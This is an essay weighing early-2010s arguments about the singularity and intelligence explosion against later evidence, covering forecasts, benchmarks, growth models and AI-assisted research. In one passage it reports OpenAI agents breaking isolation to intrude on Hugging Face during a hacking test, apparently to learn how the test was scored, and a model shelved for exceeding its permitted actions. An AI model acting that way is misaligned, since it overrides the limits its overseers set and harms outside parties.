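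Allen and Greaves were most clearly wrong in claiming that nobody could create the software without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition". In 2012 a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections change during training, easily won a major image-recognition contest after learning from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Large language models later learned to write, translate and program, at first by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. The programs that do the learning can be short. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, which can reproduce the smallest version of a 2019 model called GPT-2, has a core of about 600 lines. The finished model gets nearly all its abilities from the training text, and its makers don't know in any detail how those abilities work.

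That is close to Kurzweil's picture of a compact design plus a lot of learning. But he also expected brain research to guide the work, and it mostly didn't. The complexity brake may well be real, but it slowed brain science, which turned out not to be the only way to make progress.

Allen and Greaves had pointed out that AI couldn't, for example, infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. In the LessWrong discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one reader suspected that once a program could do this, human-level AI would not be far off. Language models have made such inferences for years. Some of these models come from the Allen Institute for AI, which Allen founded in 2014.

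### Copying a brain, or repeating evolution

Many transhumanists thought the complexity brake didn't matter because nobody would have to understand the brain. The neuroscientist David Linden had also argued in 2011 that knowledge of the brain was growing only steadily. In *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* (2011), Lincoln Cannon agreed with him, but thought people might scan a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. He used the same argument against Allen in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). The physicist Stephen Hsu, in *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), called emulation the most plausible near-term route to AI because nature had already done much of the design work, though he said it might still take more than 50 years.

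Allen and Greaves, whom Hanson quotes in *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, argued that to simulate a bird in flight, you need to know how its parts behave, not just have a complete diagram of its anatomy.

This is right, but emulating a brain would not require a science of cognition. A programmer would need to know how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, and perhaps a good deal of chemistry, but not how the neurons together produce a thought. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made this distinction in a 2008 Oxford study of brain emulation.

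Simulating even a worm's nervous system has proved difficult. Biologists published the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but 40 years later no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or how the connections change as the animal learns. In 2011, a LessWrong reader working on brain wiring agreed that both mattered, but expected no prohibitive difficulties in the next 25 years. Cannon hoped that functional magnetic resonance imaging would show the brain at work in enough detail, but it measures blood flow, and a typical measurement covers hundreds of thousands of neurons or more.

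Brain mapping has progressed since then. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple computer model that correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and start the fly feeding. The same year a team from Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of a brain, and needed 1.4 million gigabytes to store the images. Copying a human brain still looks possible in principle but a long way off. Hsu had doubted that AI would get very far in the near term without using the brain as a model, but AI got far before anyone could copy a human brain.

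Chalmers had also argued that human-level AI is possible because evolution produced intelligence without foresight. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that only intelligent creatures can ask how intelligence arose, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if that happens on one planet in a trillion. Our existence therefore proves that evolution can produce intelligence, but it is little evidence of how hard that was. Crows and octopuses are better evidence because they became clever separately from our ancestors, though neither reached human level.

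Engineers also could not simply repeat evolution. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that replaying the evolution of nervous systems in one year would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest computer at the time managed about 3 × 10¹⁶, so it was about 300 trillion times too slow even on the lowest estimate. Language models took a much shorter route by learning from text in which people had recorded the results of their thinking.

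### Is any intelligence general?

In January 2011, Szabo argued that machines had taken over mental work in pieces, first arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each of these operations improved enormously, but intelligence in general did not. He also argued that modern economies reward extreme specialisation, so specialised programs would easily beat any general-purpose mind in the market.

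The third was about learning. Szabo had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which try many variations on a design and keep the best. The algorithms need an accurate simulation to test each variation, and most of the world is too complicated to simulate. He estimated that John Koza, a pioneer of the method, had found only about 20 useful inventions with it in 20 years, mostly electronic circuits.

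Szabo concluded that AI would remain a collection of specialised programs, each extremely good at one task and very bad at all others. He added that human minds aren't general either, since many animals and machines do things that no human mind can.

One of his readers disputed the economic premise, arguing that Google wanted to answer any question a user might ask, so there was obviously demand for a machine with broad abilities. Another said it didn't matter whether human intelligence deserved to be called general, because a machine that could do almost anything an average person can do through a computer, such as programming or running a business, would transform the economy. This is a good reply, since no one's argument depended on a mind that could do everything.

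The evidence since then mostly goes against Szabo's second premise. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised mathematical systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42 and took up to three days on one problem. In 2025, a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, scored 35 within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. The general model outscored the specialised systems in one of the areas where specialised systems should have done best.

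Specialised programs still outperform general models at some tasks, such as chess and predicting the shapes of proteins. General models also use specialised programs, such as calculators and search tools. The division of labour that Szabo expected exists, but a general program often directs the specialised ones.

Szabo's point about learning has held up better. He was wrong to think that stores of knowledge like Wikipedia were nearly meaningless to a computer. But companies now improve their models by having them attempt problems repeatedly and rewarding the successes, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where this is possible. Success in caring for a patient or managing a company is much harder to check.

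Szabo also mentioned ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s that some users took for a person. He thought the share of people who could see through such programs had probably hardly changed, despite decades of faster computers. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego tested this in 2025. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then had to pick the person. They picked ELIZA 23 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been told to act like a particular kind of person, 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil has an open $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass a much longer version of the test by 2029.

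### Would anyone want it?

Stross published *Three arguments against the singularity* in June 2011, partly because readers of his novel *Accelerando* kept assuming that he believed in it. He said that he couldn't prove there would be no hard takeoff and was only guessing at the odds. The argument about AI goes like this:

1. Superintelligent AI would have to come by way of human-equivalent AI.
2. Human intelligence grew out of a body, and it survived because it helped primates to survive. Much of it is no use in a machine.
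3. People want machines that can take a hint and do human-like work. They will leave out sleep, laziness, emotional instability and motives of the machine's own.
4. A conscious machine might have rights, and switching it off might be murder, so societies may restrict the research.

So human-equivalent AI is unlikely, and superintelligent AI is unlikely too.

Stross did not want a self-driving car that argued about where to go. He favoured an idea that he had taken from another science-fiction writer, Karl Schroeder, and used in his novel *Rule 34*. Schroeder suggested centring an AI's sense of self on its user, so that it would treat the user's needs as its own. Stross thought such a machine would give us the "intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain" and would be very unlikely to try to make itself more intelligent. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator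 GiveWell, later made a related case for "tool AI".

Hanson, in *Stross on Singularity*, accepted most of this but denied that the conclusion followed. Most thoughtful believers in the singularity would agree, he wrote, that programmers would make AI helpful and leave out human failings, but that leaves open when AI will appear, how fast it will improve and how fast the economy will grow as a result. Hanson is right, because Stross uses "human-equivalent" to mean both as capable as a person and similar to a person. Superintelligence requires only the capability, and nearly all of Stross's evidence is about the similarity. Michael Anissimov made the same point by noting that engineers hadn't needed to copy a bird to fly, a fish to build a submarine or a horse to build a car.

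LessWrong readers disputed the third premise. One thought that a robot able to clean a flat, buy groceries, drive and save its owner's life during a cardiac arrest would already need enough general reasoning to be dangerous. Others argued that a machine needs no selfish motives to protect or improve itself, because even one that cares only about its assigned task will do it better if it avoids damage and becomes more capable.

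In a comment under the essay, a reader called Simon objected to Stross's reliance on nobody wanting to build such a thing. He said he could name half a dozen people who would build one tomorrow if they could, "and damn the consequences", and that he was one of them. This may be the most damaging reply, because a single exception among the people with the necessary skill and money is enough for a believer in the singularity, while Stross needs nearly all of them to hold back.

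The reply from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies rejected the contrast between human and artificial intelligence. Its writer expected the singularity to come from the two converging and connecting. That may happen, but it would leave open whether a machine could bring about the singularity alone. He also summarised an argument by Alex Knapp of Forbes that even a very capable AI would be neither independent nor well-rounded. Knapp wrote that computers lost to people at chess because they were bad at long-term strategy, but the program Deep Fritz had already beaten the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006.

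In a later comment, passed on by one of Hanson's readers, Stross said he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen". He was tired of fans demanding to know exactly when they could upload themselves. His essay had said that uploading might work, but predicted a religious war over it. LessWrong readers thought this prediction was overblown, since a largely secular country such as Japan could develop the technology.

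Stross was right about what most customers want. Companies train their chatbots to be polite and helpful, and none has built one that needs sleep. But the ethical problem hasn't stopped the research. In 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end abusive conversations, partly in case the models' welfare matters, and kept training more capable ones.

Customers also want to hand over whole jobs, so companies sell agents, which take a goal and work towards it through many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed mainly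 to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

This is much closer to what the LessWrong readers described than to Stross's serving hand. The agents didn't need human emotions or a wish for freedom to do something nobody had asked for. But demand for disobedient machines is limited, as Stross would have expected. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, after the model failed to keep reliably to what it was allowed to do.

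### When people expected it

In January 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed people at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence. They asked by what year human-level machine intelligence would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely if no global catastrophe interrupted progress. The median answers from 35 people were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, asking when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The median dates were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for a 50 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. But 72 of the 170 had attended conferences on general AI and may have been unusually hopeful. Among the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, the median date for a 50 percent chance was 2050.

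Hanson preferred to ask experts about past progress. In 2012 he reported that the few he had asked typically thought their own field had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability in 20 years, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate the rest would take 180 to 380 years. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive that same year, and had little faith in any such dates. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years after they were made, and the experts' dates were much like non-experts'.

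Katja Grace and colleagues ran a far bigger survey in late 2023, with replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer for a 50 percent chance was 2047, 13 years earlier than in their survey the year before. When they asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the median was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled opinion.

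*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used a stricter standard, requiring a system to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus (July 2026) expected a general AI much sooner, but their question defines it as a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on written exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car.

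| Forecast | Who answered | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 people at a conference | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 people, mostly AI researchers | A machine that does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
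| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | A machine better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | A machine that passes a fixed list of tests | October 2032 |

Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI have hardly moved in 15 years, although the standard has become much stricter. Those dates may be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) remarked in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

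### Have machines reached human level?

Some of those results come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about half a percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent on the standard set-up, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The model scored 99.9 percent with features that OpenAI had designed for managing its memory of the game.

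The gap between those two scores matters for judging how much of the ability is in the model itself, but less for judging what machines can do, because users get the model and the surrounding software together. Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with Szabo's claim that programs learn only what someone can simulate for them in advance, though a game is far simpler than most of the world.

Progress in mathematics was just as fast. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the research-level problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, had meanwhile corrected many faulty problems and reduced the tier to 43.

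The same systems are unreliable in ordinary work. METR rates a system by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Two days of skilled work is a lot for a machine to do alone, but few employers would keep someone who failed at half of such jobs, particularly if they couldn't predict which ones.

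People therefore still disagree about whether any of this is human-level AI. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming this for Astra, whatever the score. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, also rejected the claim, according to *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026). Much of the disagreement is about the definition. Astra is far better than an average person at mathematics, but Müller and Bostrom defined human-level AI as a machine that could do most professions, and many of those involve physical work. Stross said in a 2011 interview that he would start stocking up on canned food and ammunition if someone showed him a household robot that could clean a toilet or put a new hem on a pair of jeans. Companies now rent out toilet-cleaning robots for office buildings, where the layout stays the same, but cleaning an unfamiliar bathroom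 is much harder. Good's argument doesn't require either skill, because the profession that matters for it is AI research.

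## Would a self-improving AI speed up or slow down?

A machine that does AI research as well as its makers would lead to an intelligence explosion only if the proportionality thesis also holds, meaning that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on this premise. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentaries had concentrated on it.

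Chalmers also passed on a parody of Good's argument from a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including training teachers, so it could train even better teachers and set off a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 percent better than another may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the brain limits how much any pupil can learn. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to show that AI research is different.

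### A model with one unknown

Let I be an AI's ability to do AI research, starting at 1, and suppose it grows like this:

growth in I per year = c × I^k

The constant c sets the initial pace, and k sets how much being more able helps with the next improvement. When I rises by 10 percent, the yearly gain rises by about 5 percent if k is 0.5, by 10 percent if k is 1, and by 15 percent if k is 1.5. The proportionality premise amounts to saying that k is at least 1. With c at 0.1 a year, the results are:

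| Year | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

If k is 1, ability doubles about every seven years. If k is 1.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the next 4.1 and the one after that 2.9, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. If k is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, but growth never stops, and after 180 years the AI is a hundred times as able as it was at the start.

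The three columns also differ very little at year 5, so anyone with slightly noisy measurements from the early years would struggle to tell which column described their world.

The model has no physical limits, which is the only reason anything in it can become infinite. It also leaves out chips, electricity, experiments and any human researchers working alongside the AI. It assumes that k is constant and that ability has a natural unit, which intelligence doesn't have. In chess, for example, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten points for each point the opponent scores. A program that gains 100 rating points a year is therefore improving linearly when measured by its rating, but exponentially when measured by those odds.

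In 2013 nobody had a good estimate of k or any similar quantity. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the problem one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and conceded that nobody had modelled it formally. He described three possibilities.

In an "intelligence fizzle", an AI needs exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. If performance is the natural logarithm of the work put in, 1,000 units of work give a performance of 6.908. Adding those 6.908 units to the original work raises performance to 6.915, a gain of 0.1%, and the next round adds almost nothing.

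In an "intelligence combustion", an idea he attributed to Robin Hanson, the world economy keeps growing roughly exponentially but at a faster rate, as machines gradually take over more of the work. In an "intelligence explosion", one system improves itself much faster than everyone else can.

Yudkowsky expected an explosion, partly because of evidence from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become drastically harder to find. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified". As our ancestors came to depend on intelligence, natural selection for it may also have become stronger, which would have hidden some of the rising difficulty.

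### Hanson and the tool company

Hanson expected AI to change the economy enormously. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson had predicted that once machines could do the work of people, the world economy would double every one to twelve months, compared with about every twenty years at present. But Hanson doubted that one machine, or one small team, would cause this growth alone.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints their 2008 blog posts on the question. Hanson opened by asking readers to imagine themselves as investors. A company called UberTool says it has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret, use each generation of tools to make the next, and reveal itself when it can undercut nearly every industry in the world. Hanson asked readers what it would take to convince them that this had even a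 tiny chance of working. He thought that bursts of mutual improvement were common but usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to make a team better at its work, including improving its computers. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

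Yudkowsky replied that little of Engelbart's process fed back on itself. Better software helped the team with some tasks, but its members still did the thinking, and their brains didn't improve between 1962 and 1968. An AI that improved its own thinking would be improving the part that Engelbart couldn't. This answers the example well, but it doesn't show that an AI would need fewer insights.

In June 2011 Hanson wrote *The Betterness Explosion*, a parody much like the teacher's. Someone discovers a theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and, above all, better at developing theories of betterness, and soon rules the world. Hanson thought "intelligence" was nearly as vague as "betterness". An intelligent person or company has many separate abilities, and it is very hard to improve many of them at once unless something, such as a drug, has been holding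 them all back.

The LessWrong page *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* answers that an explosion could come from thousands of separate improvements, without one discovery that improves everything. An AI could make these improvements quickly because it is fast and easy to copy. A simpler reply is that self-improvement needs only the abilities used in AI research, as Chalmers had pointed out about programming.

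Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person that same month at Jane Street, a trading firm. Much of their disagreement was about why humans, and not chimpanzees, run the world. Yudkowsky thought a fairly small change in brain design had made an enormous difference. Hanson gave most of the credit to culture, because people can pass on what they learn and chimpanzees mostly can't. He thought a machine with a brilliant new design would still lack most of the knowledge that makes people capable.

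Hanson later described the scenario he doubted in his book *The Age of Em*, and Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In the scenario, a small team with an AI starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then finds one big innovation in the AI's design and pulls ahead of everyone.

Language models support part of each position. Hanson was right about knowledge, since the models get most of their ability from text that billions of people wrote. He was also right that ideas leak. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept many of its methods secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published a description of its training.

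But Hanson was wrong about how hard it is to improve many abilities together. The same training made models better at translation, law exams and programming. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found in 2025 that models' scores on different tests mostly rise and fall together, so a single number captures much of how capable a model is.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also found that small insights mattered less than Hanson would have expected. AI developers in 2023 needed thousands of times less computing power than in 2012 to reach the same performance. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But a big innovation gives its inventors a lasting advantage only if they can keep it to themselves. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and Google did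 not gain world dominance from it.

### Clever people and billions of minds

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2013, agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would arrive gradually if it arrived at all, but was surprised that Hanson took the possibility seriously. He argued that clever adults don't get cleverer over time, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and asked, "If they can't do it, who can?" He added that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off.

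His readers gave two somewhat conflicting replies. Some said that clever people do improve themselves, with better study habits, pencil and paper, computers and organisations. Others agreed that they don't, but said this was because nobody can edit a brain, whereas a program could have access to its own code. The second reply is better because it explains Caplan's observation about people without implying that it applies to machines. As for levelling off, a reader pointed out that the process need not stop anywhere near human ability, just as a bacterial colony stops growing only after it has filled the dish.

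Machines have since started to make the kind of change that people can't. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini models to write and test programs. It sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. Caplan was wrong that this can't happen, but such a small gain fits the sceptical view fairly well.

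In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch saw no reason to single out AI as a "mould-breaking technology" because "we already have billions of humans". He holds that a person can in principle understand anything that can be understood, so a machine might think faster or remember more but could not have a higher kind of intelligence.

Even if that is right, it is only a weak argument against a speed-up. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, lists the advantages of a digital mind, most of which are compatible with Deutsch's view. Such a mind can run on more hardware, its owners can copy it or change its code, and the copies can share a goal. Very few people do AI research, and it takes more than twenty years to raise and train another researcher. If a company with 1,000 researchers could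 run 50,000 copies of a program as good as one researcher, it would have 51 times as much research labour.

The programmer and novelist William Hertling made the same point with chess in 2014. He guessed that there were a few hundred or a few thousand very strong human players, while millions of computers could run the best chess program.

Chalmers made a similar argument from speed and numbers against Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who doubted that anything far beyond human intelligence was possible. He imagined a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thought it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if its methods were no better than ours. He is probably right, but the example assumes a being about 47 billion times as productive as one of those geniuses, if there were 300 of them working for five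 years (about 158 million seconds).

Having 51 times the labour doesn't mean making 51 times the progress, either. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and other economists calculated that it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s just to keep doubling the density of computer chips every two years.

### Naam's arithmetic

That result supports an argument by Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who taught at Singularity University. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published on Charles Stross's blog in 2014, he argued that as minds become more intelligent, the difficulty of improving them further probably grows faster than their ability to do it.

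He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A human team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2, a job of difficulty 4. The AI can do twice as much work as the team in the same time, so it can manage a job of difficulty 8. Its successor therefore has an intelligence of 2.83, the square root of 8, which is a gain of about 40 percent. The next two gains are 19 percent and 9 percent. Intelligence never exceeds 4, because an AI at that level can do a job of difficulty 16, which is just enough to build its equal.

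Naam's original post gave a more pessimistic figure. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes it as saying that the AI could design a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself". That figure was wrong, because a machine twice as intelligent as the team should at least be able to repeat what the team did. In the corrected version, the AI's intelligence still levels off, but the level it reaches depends greatly on how fast the difficulty rises.

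The calculation also makes every AI start from nothing and gives it the same amount of time. A real AI would have its own design to work from, and would only have to do the extra work of improving it. If difficulty rises with intelligence to the power p, this changes Naam's model into the growth model above, with k equal to 2 − p:

| Power p | Highest intelligence if each AI starts from nothing (team = 1) | Growth if each AI builds on the last |
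|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | Constant percentage growth (k = 1) |
| 1.1 | 2,048 | Slightly slowing percentage growth (k = 0.9) |
| 1.5 | 8 | Clearly slowing percentage growth (k = 0.5) |
| 2 | 4 | The same amount each year (k = 0) |
| 3 | 2.8 | A smaller amount each year (k = −1) |

Naam wrote that there is no takeoff unless difficulty is linear "or very close to linearly" related to intelligence. In his own model, a power of 1.1 would still allow something two thousand times as intelligent as the team. If each AI builds on the last, even his square law puts no ceiling on intelligence, though it doesn't produce an explosion. An explosion would require a power below 1, so that each further step in intelligence takes less work than the one before.

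Naam's evidence for a high power came mostly from chemistry and computing. Exact quantum calculations are infeasible for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximations take four times as much work when the problem doubles in size. Gwern replied that such figures usually apply to exact solutions of the worst cases, which almost nobody needs. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a hard problem, but by 2007 programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible.

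Protein folding, another of Naam's examples, turned out the same way. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most single proteins well enough to be useful to biologists, without simulating the physics. It learned from roughly 170,000 shapes that experimenters had worked out over half a century.

So we can't infer p for AI research from how hard a problem is in theory. Gwern also objected that Naam held the AI's resources fixed. An AI that earns money, or makes its owners want to spend more, can get more computers. This is right, but the AI would then depend on how quickly other people can supply chips and electricity, which is much closer to Hanson's picture than to a machine improving itself alone.

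Naam's second argument was that companies are already more intelligent than any person, and some of them work on making themselves more intelligent. Intel used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones, yet the doubling time stayed about the same for decades. Naam also argued that the first AI to surpass a human would not surpass all the people who had contributed to it, though the organisations that built it might want to hire it.

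Yudkowsky's answer to Engelbart also applies to Intel, since its engineers' brains did not improve with its chips. He could attribute Bloom's 18-fold rise in researchers to people having to do all the thinking. But the rise is also a warning about p. If AI research gets harder as quickly as chip design did, a company could automate its researchers, multiply them many times over, and still progress only at its usual rate.

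The philosopher David Thorstad reached a similar conclusion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), arguing that the hypothesis needs implausible assumptions about growth. One of his reasons is that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess. The chess rating scale makes that example less decisive than it looks, but his general complaint is fair. The people predicting the explosion had not shown that k was at least 1, though Naam had not shown that it was less than 1 either.

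### How long does each round take?

The speed of a feedback loop also depends on how long each cycle takes. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled only every two minutes because it needed the roughly 0.6 percent of neutrons that were released late to keep going. If the prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

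Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but the LessWrong post *Why AI may not foom* objects to the comparison. It argues that people don't think in bursts of insight that either die out or multiply, and that an AI stuck on a problem would probably fall back on a slower search. Even if the comparison fails, the arithmetic of delays applies to any self-reinforcing process.

Hertling agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff, because an AI would need time to test its improvements. In his example, an AI occupies 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea takes 10 hours of training, an hour to assess and an hour to check that nothing else has got worse. Testing them all would take 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years, because the AI has no spare computers to run tests in parallel.

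He still expected a singularity, but a slower one. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the same AI would need only 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. Every large organisation could then run thousands of copies, and people might lose control even without an intelligence explosion.

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot and later founded a company to study the brain, also thought the time needed to learn would limit how fast AI could improve. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes him as saying that intelligent machines, like people, would have to train in each field, which takes time. It answers that a superintelligence could learn through billions of copies of itself and share the results almost at once. Nobody has built anything that learns like this. Companies train models on huge numbers of attempts at once, but training a leading model still takes months.

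AI companies try out most ideas on small models first. If each test needed only 100 of the AI's 10,000 computers, the AI could run a hundred tests at a time and cut Hertling's 1.4 years to five days. But small tests can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the model, so an AI that tested it only on small models would have badly underrated it.

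Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops by how long each one takes. AI systems could write better AI software, which can go into use fairly quickly. They could design better chips, which somebody has to manufacture. Or they could help to build more chip factories, which takes years. An explosion in software alone would be the most sudden and the most likely to favour a single company. It is also the one people can now collect evidence about.

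### What the AI companies have measured

AI systems already do a lot of the work at the companies that make them. Anthropic (June 2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

If researchers spend 40 percent of their time writing code, and AI then does 80 percent of the writing instantly, their coding becomes five times as fast. But they still need 68 percent of the time they needed before, so they work only about 1.5 times as fast overall. To work ten times as fast, they would have to hand over 90 percent of everything they do, including choosing experiments and waiting for results. More code also isn't always more useful. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer,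 Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic gave a broader estimate: Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution. Even if that 26 percent no longer took any human time, the remaining work would go only about 1.35 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's finding, published the same month, that there had been no sustained twofold acceleration.

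In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI similarly claimed to have an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Outside checks are rarer, and their results are less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave questions from unpublished conference research to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both cases. Two cases aren't many, but they suggest that the agents' judgement is lagging behind their programming.

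People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Those tools are now badly out of date. METR's later results pointed towards a speed-up, but by then many programmers refused to do tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

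A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many test results, grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. This was probably not the beginning of the loop, since AI programmers can hardly have caused a speed-up that came before AI was writing more than a few percent of the code at Anthropic. Better training methods, including those behind models like o1, are a more likely cause.

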